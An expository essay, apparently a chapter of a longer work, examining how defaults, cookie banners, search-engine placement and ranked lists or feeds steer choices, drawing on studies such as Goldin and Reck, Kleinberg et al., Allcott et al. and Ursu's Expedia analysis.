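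We can learn more by making the choice easier to notice without changing what people want. Goldin and Reck call such a change a decision quality instrument. Suppose we repeat the experiment with the box in larger print, and now 60 per cent choose A when A is the default and 45 per cent when B is. By the earlier reasoning, 45 per cent always choose A, 40 per cent always choose B, and 15 per cent still follow the default. If the larger print made nobody less consistent, it turned 25 per cent of the population from followers into consistent choosers. Of those 25 percentage points, 5 went to A and 20 to B. So a fifth of these former followers prefer A, compared with two thirds of the people who were consistent all along.

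Goldin and Reck applied the basic method to a large American health care and insurance firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in 1998. Enrolment was 49.1 per cent under the old default and 85.9 per cent under the new one, so 63.2 per cent of employees were consistent, meaning they would choose the same option under either default, and 77.7 per cent of these preferred to enrol. Groups with more consistent employees also had more who preferred enrolment. This suggests that employees who followed the default were less likely to want the pension than the consistent employees. If so, between 49.1 and 77.7 per cent of all employees preferred to enrol, and the new default would have enrolled at least 8 per cent of employees against their preference. It would also have enrolled many who wanted a pension but had not asked for one.

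### When the impulsive self clicks

People can also choose something consistently without wanting it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips in a bowl. Her host concludes that she loves chips, so he refills the bowl, but she may have been hoping he would take it away.

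Kleinberg and colleagues model a user of a feed as two selves. The reflective self, which they call "system 2", judges what is worth seeing, and the impulsive self, "system 1", reacts to the current item. The user sees one item after another, and viewing each one means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else she could have been doing. While her reflective self is still interested, an item is worth *v* to her on average. After each item, her reflective self wants to go on with probability *q*, so on average it wants 1/(1 − *q*) items.

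There is also a probability *p* that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item before the reflective self can stop it. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality of the content "moreishness". Once the reflective self has had enough, the user sees another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, which cost her *W* each and give her nothing. Adding the two parts of the session together gives

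expected items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if the expected benefit is not negative. The table gives the results for *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8. With these values, the reflective self wants five items on average.

| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self (*p*) | Expected items viewed | Expected benefit |
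|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

As the content becomes harder to stop consuming, engagement rises and the user's welfare falls, until she suddenly quits the app. A company that tracked only the length of her sessions would think it was succeeding until she left, and would not know why she had.

Longer sessions can also mean that the user is better off. Suppose the items don't tempt the impulsive self but are interesting enough that the reflective self wants nine of them. The user again sees nine items on average, but her expected benefit is 18 instead of 6. The company can't tell these cases apart by session length. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. They compare such content to salad,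 which a host can safely keep refilling.

The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, but it can't observe happiness, so it relies on engagement instead. A user can therefore lose control of her evening even though nobody else's aims have replaced hers, much as in the cases of curation where Graff could find no manipulator.

Offering more options doesn't reliably help. Kleinberg and colleagues extend the model to a page that suggests several videos at once. If each thumbnail has a 20 per cent chance of tempting the impulsive self, the chance that at least one does is about 67 per cent with five thumbnails and 89 per cent with ten. A longer list gives the reflective self better videos to choose from, but it also makes the impulsive self more likely to choose instead.

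This theory does not show how moreish any actual feed is. It also assumes that the reflective self's judgement is the one that counts, which resembles giving authority to second-order desires. But Kleinberg and colleagues don't treat every impulse as harmful. In one of their examples, content that appeals to the impulsive self is also more valuable to the reflective self, and up to a point both benefit.

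### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's engagement-based ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, as a comparison that didn't depend on predicted engagement. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter, answering yes, no or indifferent.

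Comparing the two feeds would not have been enough without this question. If the ranked feed is angrier than the recent tweets, the ranking may be exploiting people's impulses, or it may be finding the angry tweets they would have picked for themselves if they could choose tweet by tweet.

Participants rated the tweets in Twitter's engagement-ranked feed slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary, and 0.06 is a very small difference.) But they rated the political tweets in the ranked feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. The ranked feed also contained more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the site when the feed is ranked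 by engagement.

Users liked the ranking's selection marginally better than the chronological one, so these results don't support the claim that the ranking generally works against them. The results do show that engagement and stated wishes can differ, as they did on politics, though even there the average difference was small.

Milli and colleagues also built a feed from participants' own ratings, using the ten tweets each person rated best out of roughly twenty. This feed was less angry than Twitter's. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the participant's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. People who get what they say they want may therefore hear less from those who disagree with them, although a pool of twenty tweets is too small to settle this.

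The study has other limits. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a large election survey, and it captured only one point in time. The ranking also influenced the chronological feed, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. Northwestern University (2026) describes a later experiment that compared feeds over two months, with weekly surveys. A feed designed to reduce the influence of extreme users cut exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

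### Whether answers are any truer than clicks

Many economists would object that a survey answer is no better evidence of what a user wants than a click. As Milli and colleagues acknowledge, economists have usually trusted choices more, because what people say may not predict what they do, and respondents may give the answers they think researchers want. Respondents also give up nothing by answering. A user may say that she doesn't want angry tweets because she would like to be the sort of person who doesn't, then enjoy reading them for an hour, and it isn't obvious that her answer reflects what she really wants better than her reading does. A survey also has its own wording and order, so its answers might be as frame-dependent as clicks.

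This is a good objection to treating survey answers as the truth, but it doesn't show that clicks are reliable. If someone's clicks and answers conflict, at least one is a poor guide to what she wants, and nobody can tell from the click alone whether it is reliable. A defender of revealed preference would have to show that the answers are wrong.

Participants seem to have been fairly frank about wanting to see less hostility towards their own side and fewer of their opponents' tweets. Politeness could explain the conflict if they rejected angry political tweets to seem civil. But the feed built from their answers contained about as much hostility towards their opponents as Twitter's did, and people trying to impress the researchers would probably have rejected that hostility too.

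People's later behaviour can also support what they say. The people who set binding limits on their own phones accepted some inconvenience to act on a reflective wish. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in a ranking can make users more likely to stay with the platform. This is only the opinion of people in the industry, but if they are right, the answers predict behaviour that clicks alone would not have predicted.

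How much weight the answers deserve depends partly on what makes a person the author of a choice. If it is endorsing the desire behind the choice, a considered answer is better evidence than a click. If it is responding to reasons, a bare yes or no is also poor evidence, because it doesn't show what would have changed the person's mind.

### Telling the histories apart

Marta, Jonas and Priya left identical records, but they would probably behave differently if the site changed the page, asked them questions or let them undo their purchases. The table shows what we should expect.

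| Customer | The site changes the order or default at random | Someone asks for reasons | The site offers a later chance to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta, who chose deliberately | She buys the same things | She mentions her father and the hotels she rejected | She keeps both, unless her plans change |
| Jonas, who accepted the default | He books the same hotel, but without cover if the box is empty | He explains the hotel but not the cover | He drops the cover if he doesn't want it |
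| Priya, who took the first hotel she saw | She books whichever hotel is first | Her reasons would fit many other hotels | She may keep everything |

Experimenters have randomly varied both defaults and rankings, which provides the strongest evidence of what affected people's choices. But this evidence is about groups rather than individuals. Testing one person repeatedly doesn't fully solve this problem because, as Goldin and Reck point out, the order in which she sees the versions may affect her choices.

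Asking people for their reasons can tell us about an individual's choice, but people can make up a reason afterwards. It is better to ask something the interviewer can check. Jonas would have trouble saying what the cover cost, and Priya couldn't name a hotel she had rejected. Asking what would have changed their minds is also more useful than asking whether they are satisfied, since Priya might be happy with the Miramar even if she didn't choose it herself.

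A chance to reverse a decision has to require a fresh choice. If the site only emails customers to say they may cancel their cover, people who never noticed the box may never open the email. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly suggest that a platform could insert a break in its feed and see who leaves. If many users leave at the break, impulse was probably keeping them there.

Suppose the researchers in the example of options A and B write to all 2,000 people a week later and require them to choose again, with neither option filled in. If 55 per cent of both groups now choose A, and the consistent choosers have not changed their minds, then of the 40 per cent who followed the default, 15 percentage points preferred A and 25 preferred B. The default had therefore given many of them the option they liked less. But if 80 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other still choose A, the followers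 may be indifferent, or they may have become attached to whichever option they received. The researchers could then offer €1 for switching, which an indifferent person would accept and an attached person might well refuse.

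## How much a default decides

A customer who leaves the box for cancellation cover ticked may have overlooked it, taken it as advice, or come to think of the cover as something she already has. Her part in the decision depends on which of these happened. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) calls these mechanisms ease, endorsement and endowment. A single default can work through more than one of them.

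### Why people keep a default

Defaults are easy to keep both because changing them takes effort and because people overlook them. A customer who decides that the box isn't worth her time has a reason for leaving it alone, but Jonas had none because he never saw it. The decision isn't yet his, though he could make it his by noticing the cover and choosing to keep it.

The more effort it takes to leave a default, the less we learn about what people want when they stay. Chileans could once decline to be organ donors by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but according to Jachimowicz and colleagues the country later required a notarised statement. Someone who objects mildly might tick a box but not visit a notary. She is still deciding, because she has weighed her objection against the trouble, but the state has made refusing so much harder that the default is no longer a nudge.

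Endorsement means reading the default as advice. The traveller might suppose that the site ticks the box because customers so often regret going without cover. If she follows that advice, she acts on a reason of her own, as she did when she asked Inês where to eat. This may be sensible if she knows little about insurance. One study that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite found that defaults have less effect on people who distrust whoever set them. This suggests that some people use their judgement when they accept a default, since distrust could not affect a customer who had not noticed the box. But if the site ticks the box because it earns €6 on every policy, the traveller has acted on a reason she would have dropped had she known.

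Endowment is harder to assess. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and the default can determine which outcome feels like a loss. Suppose the traveller weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, and the cover is worth *v* euros to her. If the box is empty, buying the cover means gaining *v* and losing €14, so she buys it only if *v* is more than 28. If the box is ticked, dropping the cover means losing *v* and gaining €14, so she drops it only if *v* is less than 7. If *v* is between 7 and 28, she leaves the box as it is.

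She has read the page, compared the options and can explain her choice, but the default determined how much weight she gave each reason. One way to judge how much this matters is to imagine showing her both versions of the page. If she then says €14 is obviously too much, the ticked box had distorted her judgement. If she still can't say which option she prefers, her values left the choice open and the default decided it.

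### Pensions and organ donors

The best-known study of defaults, Madrian and Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), examined pension enrolment at the American firm whose figures Goldin and Reck later used. Automatic enrolment there raised participation from 49 to 86 per cent. Jachimowicz and colleagues describe this as employees becoming 50 per cent more likely to take part, while Chicago Booth's *Savings in America* says that participation among new employees more than doubled. These descriptions probably differ partly because they compare the new employees with colleagues who had been at the firm for different lengths of time.

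Many of the new employees also kept the contribution rate and investment fund the firm had chosen, although few earlier employees had picked that combination. Madrian and Shea attributed this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice. An employee who had meant to save 6 per cent of her pay but left the form at 3 per cent got the pension she wanted, but her employer largely decided how much she put into it.

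This second effect can offset the first. Econlib's *nudge and stuck* (2011) quotes a passage from the published paper that mentions simulations in which automatic enrolment lowered total savings after only a few years, compared with a plan that required an active decision. Chicago Booth adds that many employees who stayed at the default rate missed part of their employer's matching contribution.

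In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) analysed nine American pension plans and found that automatic saving policies had a positive but small long-run effect on saving. Employees often change jobs, many withdraw their savings when they leave, and many opt out of scheduled increases in their contributions. Once these are accounted for, automatic enrolment raised saving by about 0.6 per cent of income, and automatic increases added another 0.3 per cent. So a default can determine whether most new employees have a pension this year but have little influence on how much they save over a career. The study doesn't show that people withdrew money to correct the default, since some may simply have needed it.

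Organ donation is the other famous example. Johnson and Goldstein, in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), asked people online whether they would be donors. According to *In the Literature* (2005), a summary in an American Medical Association journal, 42 per cent of those who had to opt in consented, compared with 82 per cent of those who had to opt out and 79 per cent of those who had to answer without a default. Respondents could change their answer with one click, so effort can't explain much of the difference.

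The opt-out default produced almost the same result as asking people to choose, as in the third group. Only the opt-in default moved the result far from that group's answers. By Goldin and Reck's reasoning, about 40 per cent of people would have followed either default, and the third group's figure of 79 per cent implies that roughly 37 of those 40 would have said yes if asked directly. Their choices depended on the framing, but the opt-out default still gave most of them what they would have chosen. However, Johnson and Goldstein remarked that defaults should have little effect on people with strong preferences, so many of those active answers may have been weakly held.

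Comparisons between countries give more striking figures, with consent rates in the high nineties in some opt-out countries and in the tens in some opt-in ones. But a person who has never thought about donation counts as consenting in the first group and not in the second. These rates also don't translate directly into transplants. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) concludes that presumed consent is one of many factors that determine how many organs people donate, and stresses investment in the health services that recover and transplant them. Explicit registration seems to matter a good deal. Kessler and Roth (2025) report that among medically suitable brain-dead patients in New England from 2010 to 2012, recovery rates were 33 to 44 percentage points higher for those who had registered. Grieving families may give less weight to presumed consent than to consent the patient gave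 explicitly.

### What the pooled studies find

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets comparing opt-in and opt-out defaults, with 73,675 participants in total. Making an option the default increased how often people ended up with it by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points in the studies with a yes-or-no choice. If an average default has an effect of that size, it determines what roughly a quarter of people end up with.

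The effect of defaults varied widely. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten were not statistically significant and two were clearly negative. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and smaller ones on environmental choices, and they suggest that people may have weaker preferences about purchases. Hotel insurance is a consumer purchase, so the average may understate the effect of the ticked box.

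They also asked two trained coders to judge how far each study's default worked through each mechanism. Defaults that seemed to convey a recommendation or represent the status quo had larger effects, while ease made no detectable difference. This result may not be reliable, because the coders were guessing from study descriptions what participants had thought, and the studies rarely varied how hard it was to opt out. None had an obstacle like the Chilean notary. If the result did hold, it would be good news for authorship, because people would be following defaults mainly for reasons of some kind. Most of the variation remained unexplained even after allowing for subject matter and mechanism.

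Decision time may account for some of it. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample, in which defaults had a larger effect when people had to decide quickly. When people had longer, the effect was trivial or absent. This points towards inattention, since people in a hurry were probably accepting the default without thinking about the choice. The experiments tested defaults that favoured some desired behaviour, so the result may not carry over to every ticked box. But it suggests that a countdown clock on the payment page would make the traveller more likely to keep whatever the site had filled in.

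Researchers disagree more sharply about nudges in general. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. But journals prefer positive results, and an average of published studies can be too high if studies that found no effect go unpublished. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) replied in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* that correcting for this reduced the average to 0.04.

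The corrected average combines defaults with reminders, labels and rewritten letters, so it could be close to zero even if defaults work well. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested the studies of defaults for publication bias and found that, if anything, large effects were missing, though they warn that their tests are unreliable when results vary this much. Still, the large, direct differences in pension enrolment and cookie consent would be hard to attribute to selective publication alone.

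DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided selective publication by obtaining every trial that two large American "nudge units" had run for government agencies. In 126 trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals. They attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, which small trials make worse. The nudge units mostly changed the wording and design of letters and emails and hardly ever changed a default. Their results are therefore a good reason to doubt large claims about steering in general, but we can learn little from them about defaults.

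### Switching people's search engine

Most experiments on defaults cover a single choice. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) followed people for two months and separated several reasons why a default might last. In spring 2024 they recruited American desktop users, nearly all of whom used Google, and asked them to install a browser extension that recorded their choice of search engine. The final sample was 1,461 people.

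The researchers randomly assigned Google users to four groups. The control group saw unrelated instructions about bookmarks. The active-choice group had to choose a default search engine and then followed instructions for setting it. A third group could earn $10 by switching their default to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, for two days, and nobody reminded them to switch back afterward. The last group could earn money, usually $10, by using Bing for two weeks, and then had to make an active choice.

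| Group | At the start | Two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | 1.2% chose to switch to Bing | Bing had 2.5% of the group's searches |
| Switched default | 81% accepted $10 to use Bing for two days | Bing had 46% of searches by those who accepted |
| Paid trial, then active choice | 58% switched for $10 | Bing had 35% of searches by those who accepted, across all payments |

Requiring people to choose a search engine made almost no difference. Most Google users kept Google even though switching took no extra effort, which seems to show that they wanted it. Bing users were more likely to switch, and 14 per cent of them moved to Google. Allcott and colleagues point out that, on this evidence, a law requiring every browser to offer this choice could even increase Google's share.

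In the paid trial, people similar to those in the active-choice group used Bing for two weeks, and a third of those who switched then chose to keep it. When those who kept it were asked why, 66 per cent said that Bing was better than they had expected and 57 per cent said that they had got used to it. So the people who actively chose Google had made a real choice, but many had based it on too low an opinion of Bing. Asking people to choose doesn't give them the experience they might need to choose well.

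The switched default had the most lasting effect. Among those who accepted the $10, Bing's share of searches fell from 100 per cent to 66 per cent after a week, 60 per cent after two weeks and 46 per cent after two months. When Allcott and colleagues surveyed some of the people who had stayed, 42 per cent said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38 per cent said they preferred Bing. If their answers are typical, about a fifth of those who accepted the money were still using Bing two months later because they forgot to switch back or found it too much effort.

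The comparison with the paid trial supports their accounts. People in the trial had used Bing for longer and so had more chance to come to like it, yet fewer of them stayed. After two weeks they had to say whether they wanted to keep Bing or go back to Google, whereas the others had to remember to reconsider on their own. Some of the others who stayed on Bing would presumably have gone back to Google if someone had asked them.

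The people who came to prefer Bing are different because a default changed what they wanted. None of the three mechanisms quite describes this, and Goldin and Reck's method rules it out by assumption. These people now have a good reason to use Bing, based on their own experience, and by most accounts of authorship the continuing choice is theirs. But they would never have had that reason if their default had stayed the same. A company that keeps its place as the default can prevent people from discovering that they would like something else, without interfering with any of their choices.

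A payment of $1 raised Bing's share to 31 per cent during the two weeks, so many users were close to indifferent and lose very little when a default decides for them. At $25 Bing's share was only 74 per cent, which suggests that some people strongly preferred Google. Allcott and colleagues built these differences into a model in which switching costs are negligible but 34 per cent of users never consider the choice. The model predicts that making Bing the default on every browser would raise its market share by 39 percentage points and leave the average consumer $73 a year worse off, because many people who strongly prefer Google would fail to switch. It also predicts that if browsers started with Bing and asked people to choose after they had used it for a while, Google's share would fall by 15 percentage points and consumers would be about as well off as before.

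These are predictions from a model of desktop users, and the sample came from a paid survey panel whose members were younger and better educated than most Americans. The switched-default group had only 136 people. They had also agreed to the change, unlike someone who buys a laptop and never learns there was a choice. If even these people forgot, inattention is probably at least as common among people who were never told.

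### Closing a cookie banner

Many people who close a cookie banner are wrong about what the site will do by default. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) asked 563 Americans to install a browser extension that replaced websites' banners with one of six designs, chosen at random for each person and website. Participants first visited about 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week. The extension passed their choices on to the websites wherever it could, so those choices usually took effect.

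The plainest banner had buttons for accepting all cookies, rejecting all but the essential ones and opening the settings, plus an "X" to close it. During ordinary browsing, people accepted all cookies 61 per cent of the time, rejected the non-essential ones 14 per cent of the time and closed the banner 22 per cent of the time. In the final survey, 39 per cent of those who accepted gave trust in the website as a reason, 22 per cent convenience and 18 per cent wanting the site to work properly.

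On cookie banners, moving an option behind an extra click had a much larger effect than changing its colour or position. Hiding the reject button lowered rejections by 17.8 percentage points, from 24 per cent, on the assigned sites and by 9.4 points during ordinary browsing. When the accept button was hidden, acceptance fell by 43 points during ordinary browsing, and most of those people closed the banner instead of looking for the button. Putting the accept button at the top raised acceptance by less than four points, and also greying out the alternatives had no detectable further effect.

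Both results suggest that many people's preferences about cookies, whichever way they lean, are too weak to make them click once more. The extra click can still do harm. A person who would have rejected cookies if she had seen the button, but gives up when she has to search for it, is tracked because a designer wanted her to be and relied on her caring too little to keep looking.

When a person closes the banner, the website's default applies, which in the United States usually means accepting cookies. Yet 52.2 per cent of participants thought closing the banner meant rejecting them, 21.7 per cent thought it meant accepting them, and the rest were unsure or gave no clear answer. If the people who close banners hold these beliefs in the same proportions as everyone else, about 11 per cent of ordinary visits with the plain design end with tracking that the visitor thought she had refused.

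These visitors are worse off than Jonas. He had no view about the cover because he didn't see the box, but they saw the banner, decided what they wanted and acted on it, and the website did the opposite. They responded well to their reasons, given what they believed, but the outcome doesn't depend on those reasons in the way they think. They can't easily find this out, because a website that tracks them looks the same as one that doesn't.

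Farronato and colleagues estimate that about 62 per cent of people want to accept cookies and about 30 per cent want to reject them. The best banner in their model therefore shows every option plainly and accepts cookies, rather than refuses them, when someone closes it. This banner would be worth about $0.60 a week to each user compared with current American practice, and telling people what closing it does would add about $0.20.

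A much larger gain, about $3.70 a week, would come from letting people choose once in their browser instead of on every site. Participants spent an average of 7.34 seconds on each plain banner while browsing as usual, and visited about 53 different sites a week. The sums depend on valuing that time at an average hourly wage, which is generous because people might otherwise have spent those seconds waiting for a page to load. But 62.4 per cent of participants said they would prefer a browser setting. With one, they would click less often but probably make more of the decision themselves, since one considered choice would replace dozens of reflexive clicks. Lin (2026), a later version of the paper, found similar attitudes in a separate American sample and a European one.

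### Defaults in court

Courts have begun to rule on defaults, although their concern is competition and users' rights, not authorship. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through contracts that made it the default on other companies' browsers and phones. He found that about half of all searches in the United States went through places that these contracts covered. Google spends about $26 billion a year on them, according to the ruling as Allcott and colleagues cite it. That spending suggests that Google expects many users to keep the default, although it has long argued that competition is only a click away.

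Mehta also relied on Bing's share of searches in Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default and handles about 80 per cent. People who keep Edge may like Microsoft's products more than others do, so this figure alone doesn't isolate the effect of the default. Google's internal experiments suggested that the company could make its search results significantly worse without losing significant revenue. If people would stay with a noticeably worse search engine, its quality can't fully explain why they stay.

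Allcott and colleagues reversed the order of Bing's results on each page for some people in the paid trial. These people gave Bing lower ratings, but the fall in its market share was too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment could have missed a drop of up to nine percentage points, so it only weakly supports the claim that people put up with worse results.

Mehta's view that defaults are powerful is compatible with the experiment, in which hardly anyone switched when asked to choose. The contracts can protect Google without holding back people who want to leave, because users who never come across another search engine have little reason to want one. In September 2025 Mehta barred exclusive contracts but let Google keep paying for default placement, and he declined to require choice screens. The experiment suggests that choice screens would have changed little by themselves. Google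 appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department appealed the following month.

A Dutch case concerned a default that returned after people had rejected it. Facebook and Instagram let users switch from a feed based on profiling to one that wasn't, but switched them back when they moved to another part of the app or reopened it. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued the platforms' owner, Meta, and the Amsterdam District Court ruled for the group on 2 October 2025, four weeks before a national election. It held that the design was a prohibited "dark pattern" under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, because it interfered with users' ability to make a free choice. The court ordered Meta to make the non-profiled feed easy to reach and to preserve the user's choice, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta said it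 would appeal.

Instagram users who forgot to switch feeds again lost a choice they had made for themselves, whereas people who forgot in the search experiment kept a setting they had accepted for two days. Suppose a user who wants the non-profiled feed opens the app ten times a day and remembers to switch twice. She chose the same feed every time she thought about it, but the company's records show the profiled feed in eight of the ten sessions, which an analyst could easily mistake for her preference.

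## How much a ranking decides

A traveller has to click on a hotel in a list to choose it, whereas a pre-ticked box takes effect even if she does nothing. The order of the list can therefore influence her choice only by affecting which hotels she looks at and what she thinks of them.

### Looking and liking

Research on clicks often starts from a simple position model, which keeps these two steps apart:

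chance of a click = chance that she looks at the position × appeal of the item

An item's appeal is the chance that someone who looks at it will click on it. Suppose a site lists two hotels. Every traveller looks at the hotel listed first, and 60 per cent also look at the second. Hotel A has an appeal of 30 per cent and hotel B has an appeal of 25 per cent.

| Order | Clicks on hotel A | Clicks on hotel B |
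|---|---|---|
| A first | 30% | 0.6 × 25% = 15% |
| B first | 0.6 × 30% = 18% | 25% |

Whichever hotel comes first gets more clicks, although the travellers have the same tastes in both rows. The order alone decides which hotel looks more popular, but only a minority of the individual clicks depend on it. Out of 100 travellers, 18 click on A in either order and another 12 click on it only when it is first. For B the figures are 15 and 10. So the choice is frame-dependent for two fifths of the people who would like each hotel.

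A ranking can also produce the clicks that keep it in place. If the site starts with B at the top and then sorts hotels by clicks, it will record 25 per cent for B and 18 per cent for A, so B will stay there. A hotel in second place would need about 1.7 times the appeal of the one above it (1 divided by 0.6) to overtake it. The site could correct for this by dividing A's 18 per cent by 0.6, which gives A's true appeal of 30 per cent, but it would first have to find out what share of people look at second place.

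The model leaves out at least two effects. A traveller who likes the first hotel may stop there, so an appealing hotel can take clicks from the one below it. She may also treat a high ranking as a recommendation, as some people do with a default, so moving a hotel up the list can make it more appealing as well as easier to find.

### Hotels in random order

Travel sites try to put better hotels at the top of a list, so comparing clicks on the top and bottom hotels doesn't reveal the effect of position. Expedia avoided this problem between November 2012 and June 2013 by showing some customers the available hotels in random order. In a doctoral dissertation, *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2016) analysed 166,036 searches, about a third of which had produced a random list.

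The random lists ordered hotels by chance, so those at the top were no better than the others. Users were still about 6.2 percentage points more likely to click on a hotel in the first five places than on one in 21st place or lower. For the next five places, the advantage was 2.7 points. These differences are large, since users clicked on the average hotel in only about 4 per cent of the searches that displayed it.

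But once someone had opened a hotel's page, its place in the list made no detectable difference to whether they booked it. Under Expedia's usual ranking, by contrast, higher hotels got more clicks and more bookings per click. Ursu concludes that anyone using only records from the usual ranking would overestimate the effect of position, since some of those bookings happened because Expedia had put suitable hotels first.

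The order thus strongly affected which hotels a customer considered, but apparently not how she judged them. That left her more control over the decision than if it had affected both, because she could still reject a bad hotel at the top of the list. But a hotel that gets twice as many clicks also gets twice as many bookings if the same share of clicks become bookings. A traveller may judge the Miramar entirely on its merits without ever opening the page for the Estrela.

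Ursu also tested whether people treated the order as advice. In most lists, Expedia reserved the 5th, 11th, 17th and 23rd places for advertisements offering an unnamed hotel at a discount. Each advertisement pushed the hotels below it down one place without changing their relative order. People were less likely to click on a hotel pushed down this way, and Ursu infers that a high place saves effort rather than signalling quality. The test is good evidence that effort matters but weaker evidence that the order never works as advice, because someone who judged a hotel by how far down the screen it was would have behaved the same way.

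The effect of one position in a ranking is modest when measured in money. The journal version of *The Power of Rankings* (2018) estimates it at $1.92 on average, down from $2.64 in the dissertation. Some earlier studies that did not randomize the order of their lists produced estimates as high as $35. At $1.92 per position, a traveller with a strong reason to want a particular hotel will scroll past many others to reach it.

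Like the alphabetical list in the first section, the random lists affected people's choices without serving anyone's aims.

The data are old, cover only the first page of results, and exclude people who looked at a list but clicked on nothing. In a companion set of searches for Manhattan hotels on a similar site, Ursu found that people considered only the first page 67 per cent of the time, so the quality of hotels on later pages usually made little difference.

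### What the site earns from the order

A site that knows how position affects clicks can choose the order that earns it the most money, which might hurt its customers. Greminger (2022), in *Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings*, used the same Expedia records to test whether it does.

For example, moving hotel A from second place to first gains it 12 clicks per 100 travellers, while the same move gains hotel B only 10, because more people like A and so it benefits more from being seen. Suppose clicks on either hotel are equally likely to become bookings and the site takes the same percentage of the price from both. The site's extra commission is then proportional to 12 times A's price if it moves A up, or 10 times B's price if it moves B up. It therefore earns more by putting A first unless B costs at least a fifth more.

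Greminger found that cheaper hotels and those with other desirable features gained more from a high position in the random lists. He then estimated a model of how people scroll and click, and used it to simulate other orders. Rankings designed to raise revenue increased it by up to 14.9 per cent compared with a random order. They also increased consumers' welfare by up to 0.92 per cent, almost as much as the 0.98 per cent under the best ranking for consumers.

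This is some of the best evidence for the view that these systems mostly help people get what they want, but it comes from a model, and the size of the benefit depends heavily on which model one uses. Ursu's dissertation estimated that, compared with Expedia's own ranking, ranking hotels by what customers value would be worth $28.69 to the average customer, about a fifth of the purchase price. Expedia's ranking should have left less room for improvement than a random list.

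The result also depends on the site taking the same percentage from every hotel. Suppose A and B both cost €100, but A pays 12 per cent commission and B pays 18 per cent. If every click became a booking, first place would bring in an extra €144 in commission per 100 travellers if A had it and €180 if B had it. The site would then put B first, although more travellers would like A.

### Measuring the power to steer

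Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a general measure of how far a company can steer the people who use its system. They define performative power as

*P* = sup over *f* in *F* of (1/|*U*|) Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z_f*(*u*))]

The sum runs over every user *u* in the set *U*. For each user, *z*(*u*) is what she does now and *z_f*(*u*) is what she would do if the company took action *f*, such as changing the ranking. "Dist" measures the difference between the two in whatever way suits the question, E is an average over chance, and "sup" means, roughly, the largest value that any action in the set *F* could produce. Suppose hotel A is first, the outcome is whether a traveller clicks on it, and the site's only possible action is to swap the two hotels. If moving A down leads nobody to start clicking on it, performative power is 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12.

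The measure compares how each person behaves under two arrangements, so opposite changes by different people don't cancel out. If a new layout made 10 per cent of travellers start clicking on A and another 10 per cent stop, total clicks on A would stay the same, but performative power would be at least 0.20. An experimenter who compared only the totals would miss this. Such experiments therefore give a lower limit on performative power, and Hardt and colleagues prove that the average effect of swapping two items cannot exceed it.

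Whether an effect counts as large depends on what it is compared with. Hardt and colleagues cite an earlier study of search advertising in which moving an advertisement from second place to first gained it 0.48 clicks per 100 showings. An advertiser would care about this, because it is a 21 per cent increase on the 2.33 clicks per 100 that second place attracted. But the net gain is less than one click per 200 showings, and in nearly all showings the user ignores the advertisement in either position.

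Performative power also describes what a company could do, even if it never does it, as with the hotel site that is ready to mark other hotels as sold out. Hardt and colleagues treat high performative power as a reason to look more closely, and say that showing harm requires further argument. In their theoretical model, a company has more power when it can tailor its decisions to each person. Competition reduces that power, and it falls to zero when two companies offer perfect substitutes. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later survey, adds that investigators can use the measure to assess what a platform might do or to judge what it has already done.

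### Swapping search results

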